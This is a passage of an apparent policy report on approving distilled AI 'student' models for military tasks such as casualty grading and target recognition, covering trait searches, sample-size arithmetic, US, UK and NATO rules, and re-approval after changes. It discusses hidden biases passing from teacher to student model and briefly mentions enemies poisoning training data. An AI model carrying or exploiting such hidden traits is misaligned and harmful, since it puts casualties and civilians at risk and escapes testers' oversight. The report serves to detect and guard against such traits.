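Two other methods cover narrower cases. If examiners know which trait to look for, they can compare the change in the student's activations with the direction that the trait produces in the teacher, as Blank and colleagues did. *Channel Location* reports a detector for traits that consist of a preference for particular tokens. In the tested setting, it ranked an affected student above an unaffected one over 99% of the time.

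If a search finds a trait, further training may remove it. Askin and colleagues took models that gave harmful answers and trained them on good answers to one kind of request. In most cases the rate of harmful answers fell almost to zero, even when the good answers concerned a different subject or task. They suggest this was easy because the models had already received extensive safety training. A bias in casualty grading may be harder to remove, since the model may never have learned to grade all patients equally.

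### What a trait could look like in the evacuation student

An inherited trait in a student with fixed outputs would appear as a bias in its errors. For example, the evacuation student might underrate the urgency of 2% of requests for the force's own soldiers but 3% of those for wounded prisoners. It would code clear cases correctly and show the bias only on ambiguous messages.

Overall accuracy barely shows this. If prisoners make up 5% of patients, the lean raises the overall rate of underrating from 2% to 2.05%. To find it, testers have to compare the two groups directly. The number of cases they need in each group is approximately

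*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that it finds a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 2% and 3%, *n* is about 3,800.

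At one minute per message, medics would need about 127 hours to label the messages in both groups. If the testers drew messages at random, they would need about 76,000 to get 3,800 that concern prisoners. Even then, the test would miss a bias of this size one time in five. Larger biases take far fewer cases to find. If the student underrated 6% of prisoners instead of 3%, about 370 cases in each group would be enough.

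These figures apply when testers already suspect a bias against prisoners. If testers don't know where the bias lies and compare ten pairs of groups, they need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number to about 6,500 cases per group.

Testers can avoid most of this work by using matched pairs. They take a message about a soldier, change only the words that identify the patient to make him a prisoner, and run both versions. The urgency should stay the same, so nobody has to code the messages. A medic should still check that the changed words don't affect the medical facts. If the lean lowers the urgency of 1% of the prisoner versions and nothing else changes, about 800 pairs are enough for the same significance and power, and the student can process them in under three minutes.

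Paired test messages reveal only the biases that testers think to check. The student model might respond to a foreign name, a place or a writing style associated with one group, rather than to the word "prisoner". Testers still need real messages from each group to find these biases.

### Where fixed outputs make traits harmless

Most of the traits in these experiments would have no effect on a student that outputs only 28 scores, and the remaining harms are easier to list. With five levels of urgency, there are only 20 ways to mistake one level for another, and testers can count how often each occurs. For many functions, restricting the output like this is a good answer to the worry about inherited traits.

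However, a short list of outputs doesn't by itself stop a trait from passing to the student. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected weaker transfer when they restricted the teacher's numbers from three digits to two and then to one, because the teacher had less room to express its preference for a particular animal. Instead, transfer became stronger for nearly every animal. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal. Their students later answered questions in free text, so the experiment didn't test a fixed output layer, but it doesn't support the idea that a short list of codes blocks the signal.

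Whether an inherited lean matters depends on what happens when the student gives one permitted output instead of another, and on whether anyone notices.

| Function | Possible lean | Who would notice | Are fixed outputs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits on parcels | Reads one digit as another too often | The depot, when parcels go astray | Yes |
| Coding the pickup signal | Favours "panels" over "smoke" | The sender, on the confirmation screen | Mostly |
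| Grading casualties | Rates one group as less urgent | Probably nobody, from a single case | No |
| Reporting any vessel over 50 metres | Misses one type of vessel | An operator with another sensor | Partly |
| Recognising targets | Labels one type of civilian boat as a warship | Possibly nobody before a strike | No |

The sender can catch a wrong pickup signal on the confirmation screen because they know which signal the unit is using. They are less likely to catch a wrong urgency code, because "priority" instead of "urgent" looks reasonable in any one case. A tendency to choose "priority" becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of cases.

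Target recognition is the worst case because the fixed outputs are dangerous. A student model that can output only *warship* or *fishing boat* can still cause an attack on fishermen by mislabeling their boat. The crew can't correct the label, and the operator may have no other source of information. Collecting enough test examples is also harder than for evacuation requests. Testers would need about 3,800 independent sightings of each type of boat to tell a 3% error rate from 2%, and few forces have that many sightings of a particular foreign fishing fleet. Testers can digitally repaint hulls to make matched pairs, but only for features they already suspect.

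When a student model's label identifies a target, developers can rule out a large bias involving the groups they have thought of, but not a small bias or one that depends on a feature they don't suspect. It is safer to give the student a task whose label doesn't identify a target, such as reporting every vessel above a certain length.

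## Approving a student for military use and approving it again after changes

A student that reports long vessels and one that labels targets would also go through different approval procedures, because the strictest US rules apply only to weapons. Nobody wrote the main rules with distillation in mind, so an approval authority has to work out what they require of a student and what to ask about its teacher.

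### US rules for weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Under the directive, as under the UN negotiators' definition, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and engages targets without human intervention. The directive would cover a student that picks out ships for a missile to attack, but it doesn't cover the evacuation student, which isn't part of a weapon.

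For such a student, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon has to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning.

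The directive doesn't mention distillation. Its closest provision requires that the relevant staff be able to audit data sources. A student's data sources include its teacher's answers, which an auditor can read, but it is unclear whether the auditor must also be able to examine the teacher itself.

Software that chooses targets for other weapons is a borderline case. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include such software. Even under that definition, a student that proposes targets to a commander, as in the 4th Infantry Division's exercises, wouldn't count, because a person still decides whether to fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

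The directive may soon change. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed on 3 September, but as far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon had published no new text by early December. Gallego (2026), a US senator, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. One of his concerns was that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an incident.

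### US rules for testing, software and contracts

NSPM-11 applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, including the evacuation student. It requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which fits a student with a written operating domain. Its definition of robustness is harder to apply because it includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. The evacuation student is supposed to decline messages outside its domain by answering "not a single evacuation request", so the authority would have to count that answer as good performance.

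The memorandum also ordered standard test methods for AI by early October 2026, but the agencies may keep some of them classified. The memorandum mentions distillation only as a form of attack that AI companies need help preventing.

The closest US rule on the origin of training outputs concerns ordinary software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 at the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software in that software's evidence package. The instruction is aimed at AI tools that write code. On a broad reading, it would also cover a teacher whose answers trained a student, but the reported wording doesn't make this clear.

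The same instruction bars developers from entering non-public information into generative AI services unless the services run on the department's own systems and have its approval. Soldiers' messages from exercises would presumably count as non-public, in which case developers couldn't send them to a teacher model on a provider's public service.

The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, which relies on another outlet's reporting, describes contract language from October 2026. The language is meant to promote political neutrality, but it rests on a White House budget office memo that also covers disclosure. A vendor that adapts someone else's language model may have to disclose its fine-tuning, filters and system prompts. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. The templates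 also note that what a contractor can disclose depends on its relationship with the model's developer. A company that distilled a student from a closed teacher could describe its own work in full but might know almost nothing about how the provider trained the teacher.

### Aviation, British and NATO rules

Military airworthiness rules apply to a student on an aircraft if its failure could make the flight unsafe, so they would matter for a student that steers a drone around obstacles and much less for one that only reports ships. Aviation software standards call for developers to trace code back to written requirements, which doesn't work for weights learned from data. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324, to fill this gap. They have limited its first edition to models that finish learning before use, which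 would include a frozen student but exclude one that keeps learning in the field.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing distillation. Its *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper* (2024) has objectives for "surrogate models", which imitate another model that is too large or slow to use. The applicant must record how accurate the original is and identify any uncertainty the imitation adds. This is easier for the ACAS Xu networks, which imitate a table, than for a student of a general language model, because the language model's accuracy on soldiers' messages is unknown until medics measure it. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, although military authorities often borrow civil rules.

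The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, so a named person would answer for a student's approval. Under NATO's principles, people should be able to understand and trace AI, including through its sources and the procedures behind it. The principles don't mention distillation, but a force could reasonably treat the teacher as one of those sources.

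### The evidence file

No rule lists the evidence needed to approve a distilled student, so the authority has to draw up its own list. The table shows what the file for the evacuation student might contain.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Function and operating domain | The edition of the form, the permitted messages, the 28 outputs, and the cost of each kind of error |
| Teacher | Provider, exact version, dates of use, instructions, settings, licence, and results with other teachers |
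| Training data | Every message and code, who or what wrote each, what the filters removed, and what medics corrected |
| Starting weights | The base model's file, its supplier, and any known relation to the teacher |
| Training and compression | The loss formula, the optimizer, any adapter, and every later step up to the final file |
| Comparison with the teacher | Agreement in each subgroup, and leftover abilities that retraining revived |
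| Tests and proofs | Results for the final file, the source of the test messages, and the exact conditions proved |
| Trait searches | Each suspected trait, the method, and the smallest bias that the search could have found |
| Known limits | Weak subgroups, inputs the student fails to reject, and conditions nobody tested |
| Instructions for soldiers | What the student does, what to check on the screen, and when to use the blank form |

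The teacher and the starting weights need separate entries because people easily confuse them. In a Stanford experiment, the student's starting model was Meta's Llama and its teacher was one of OpenAI's models, but *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes the experiment as distilling Llama into a student for $600, compared with $82,000 for training Llama. An examiner who investigated only Llama would have missed the source of the training answers.

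The authority also needs a way to confirm that a device runs the approved file. Software can compute a file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. If the approval record includes the student's hash, a device can compute the hash of its own copy at every start and run the file only if the two hashes match.

A negative result from a trait search means little unless readers know how sensitive the search was. A finding of "no bias against prisoners" could rest on 50 matched pairs or 5,000, so the file should state how many pairs the testers ran and how likely those pairs were to expose a bias of a given size.

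Soldiers need much less information, but it has to concern the decisions they make. An overall error rate is less useful to a medic than knowing that the student codes only what the sender states, that it handles English and the wartime form, and that urgency is the code most worth checking. The authority should test these instructions on soldiers too, since a confirmation screen offers no protection if people press "send" without reading it.

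### When the teacher is closed

An authority can examine the student and its training data, but not a closed teacher's weights. It therefore can't search those weights for traits or use them to check whether the teacher and the student's base model have a common ancestor. It has to rely on the provider's disclosures and the teacher's outputs.

The provider may also change the teacher model without changing its name. A finished student no longer depends on the teacher, but developers who later collect more training answers may unknowingly get them from a different model. To detect this, they can keep 200 messages with the teacher's original codes and, before each new batch, have the teacher code them again with its randomness turned off. If the new version codes 2% of such messages differently, the chance that all 200 codes stay the same is under 2% (0.98<sup>200</sup>).

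NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, which they can do through contracts, that no company disables, degrades or materially modifies a system that troops depend on unless the government approves. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* links this provision to a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted as a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The provision may not protect access to a teacher, because troops in the field depend on the student. A force that wants notice of changes to a teacher should ask for it in the contract.

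Permission to distil is separate from permission for military use. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. This would override a provider's restrictions on military purposes, but it may not override a ban on training competing models on the outputs, such as the one in OpenAI's terms. The evidence file should therefore include written permission specifically for distillation. Without it, a provider that alters its answers to spoil unauthorised copies might also spoil the force's student.

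A force avoids most of these problems by downloading the teacher, though it may still not know what the teacher's developers trained it on.

### Changes that reopen approval

Retraining a neural network can change any of its answers, and engineers cannot list its operating states to see which ones an update affects, as they can with ordinary weapons software.

A recent Pentagon policy limits repeat safety reviews of counter-drone systems, some of which may use a detector that distinguishes drones from birds. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Authorities are to use earlier test data for comparable decisions and can give interim or time-limited approvals.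 If an authority takes no action within 30 days, the applicant notifies the office of the Secretary of War. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the secretary reissued what appears to be the same memo in November.

The policy saves work when nothing important has changed, but the release doesn't define what counts as a material change to a learned model. The safest approach is to treat every new file as a new configuration, then use the type of change to determine how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

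| Change | Evidence that still applies | What the developers have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, different compression | Description of the function, records of teacher and data | Tests, proofs and trait searches on the new file |
| More data from the same teacher | Description, teacher record | Checks on the new data, and all work on the finished student |
| New teacher | Description, test design | Licence, teacher audit, training data, and all work on the finished student |
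| New starting weights | Description, teacher record, training data | Search for leftover abilities, and all other work on the finished student |
| Retraining in the field | Description | Nearly everything, for each unit's version |
| New edition of the form | Records of teacher and starting weights | Description, affected training codes, and all work on the finished student |
| Same file, new users or conditions | Everything about how the developers made the student | Tests on messages from the new users or conditions |
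| Fault discovered in the teacher | Test results unrelated to the fault | A search for that fault in the student |

Field retraining is the most disruptive of these changes. Heininger describes the Army's plan to let soldiers fine-tune models, which could help a unit whose slang or accent the student misreads. But if 20 units each fine-tune the evacuation student on their own messages, the Army has 20 different students, and the original test results apply to none of them. The units could instead send their messages to the developers, who would retrain one student for everyone. In the meantime, units could adjust the ordinary software around the student, such as the list of words that trigger a confirmation request.

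The last two changes in the table don't alter the file, so checking its hash won't detect them and someone has to monitor the student in use. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The ten were selected from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Monitoring the evacuation student could take little work. If the device sends the soldier's words along with the codes, medics can review a sample each month and count the errors.

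### Pressure for speed

The January strategy memo orders the department's AI office to work with vendors so that troops can use the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and lists test and evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, which might include much of Directive 3000.09.

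A serious argument supports this. *Defining Autonomy* points out that Russia already fields autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, so waiting is also risky. It recommends that US forces start experimenting in their own exercises and systematically evaluate how each system behaves and fails. For the evacuation student, exercises would also supply the new messages that every round of testing needs. If the student makes fewer mistakes than a medic who fills in the form under fire, each month of delay leaves some casualties with worse evacuation requests.

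However, the 30-day criterion makes more sense for general models than for bounded students, because it applies to models that vendors release and a student isn't one. A force doesn't necessarily need a new student each time a stronger general model comes out, since the task of coding evacuation requests stays the same and a stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The developers have a reason to replace the student only if a new one does clearly better on messages that medics have coded.

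Frequent replacement also weakens the tests. A student that fails on one message in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test designed to reject it. If developers submit a new student of that quality every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. To keep the yearly risk at 5%, each student would have to handle about 5,455 test messages without a failure instead of 2,995. Medics would then have to code about 65,000 new messages a year.

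### Refined commercial models or purpose-built ones

Elbaum wants to speed up the whole process. He argues that rivals can distil a public American model so quickly that the US loses its advantage before the Pentagon has finished integrating the model. He proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside AI companies and negotiate exclusive access to important new models before their release. The Pentagon would then refine these models into specialised military assets, using fresh data from the theatre of operations and "automated safety floors".

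Bounded students could be one kind of specialised asset, and some safety floors for them are easy to automate. For each new evacuation student, software could rerun the listed misspellings and matched pairs in hours instead of weeks, and reject any student that scores below a set minimum. But developers who submit many students to the same automated tests will gradually select for students that pass those tests. The tests also cover only traits that someone has thought of, and medics are still needed for new messages. Automated floors are therefore more useful for rejecting bad students early than for justifying approval.

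Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker reach the opposite conclusion in *Mind the Gap* (2024). They argue that commercial general models contain personal data that can contribute to surveillance and targeting, and that using these models gives attackers more ways into military systems. For instance, an enemy could plant harmful text on websites where companies collect training data. They conclude that militaries may need to keep their AI entirely separate from commercial models, which favours purpose-built models trained on data the force controls.

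A student distilled from a commercial teacher wouldn't satisfy them, because its training answers come from the kind of model they want to exclude. Later research on subliminal learning gives this concern some support, though the risk is smaller if the teacher supplied only codes. Elbaum's approach also has a practical advantage for language tasks, because a force's own messages are too few to teach a model English.

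Another objection to specialised models of either kind is that each one needs its own evidence file, and the Pentagon has few people to review them. KJZZ reports that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps educate staff about the department's guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. Policy also favours shared tools over single-purpose ones. Under NSPM-11, agencies should make AI technologies available for multiple missions where possible, and the Pentagon's software instruction makes reuse the default.

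The work of approval depends only partly on the number of models, because a general model that does ten jobs still needs ten descriptions and ten sets of tests. If its provider updates it every month, an authority that tests every job after each update must complete 120 approvals a year. Ten students retrained once a year need ten approvals, and so does a general model that the force keeps unchanged for a year. But if all ten students learned from the same teacher and someone finds a fault in it, all ten must be searched again for faults at once.
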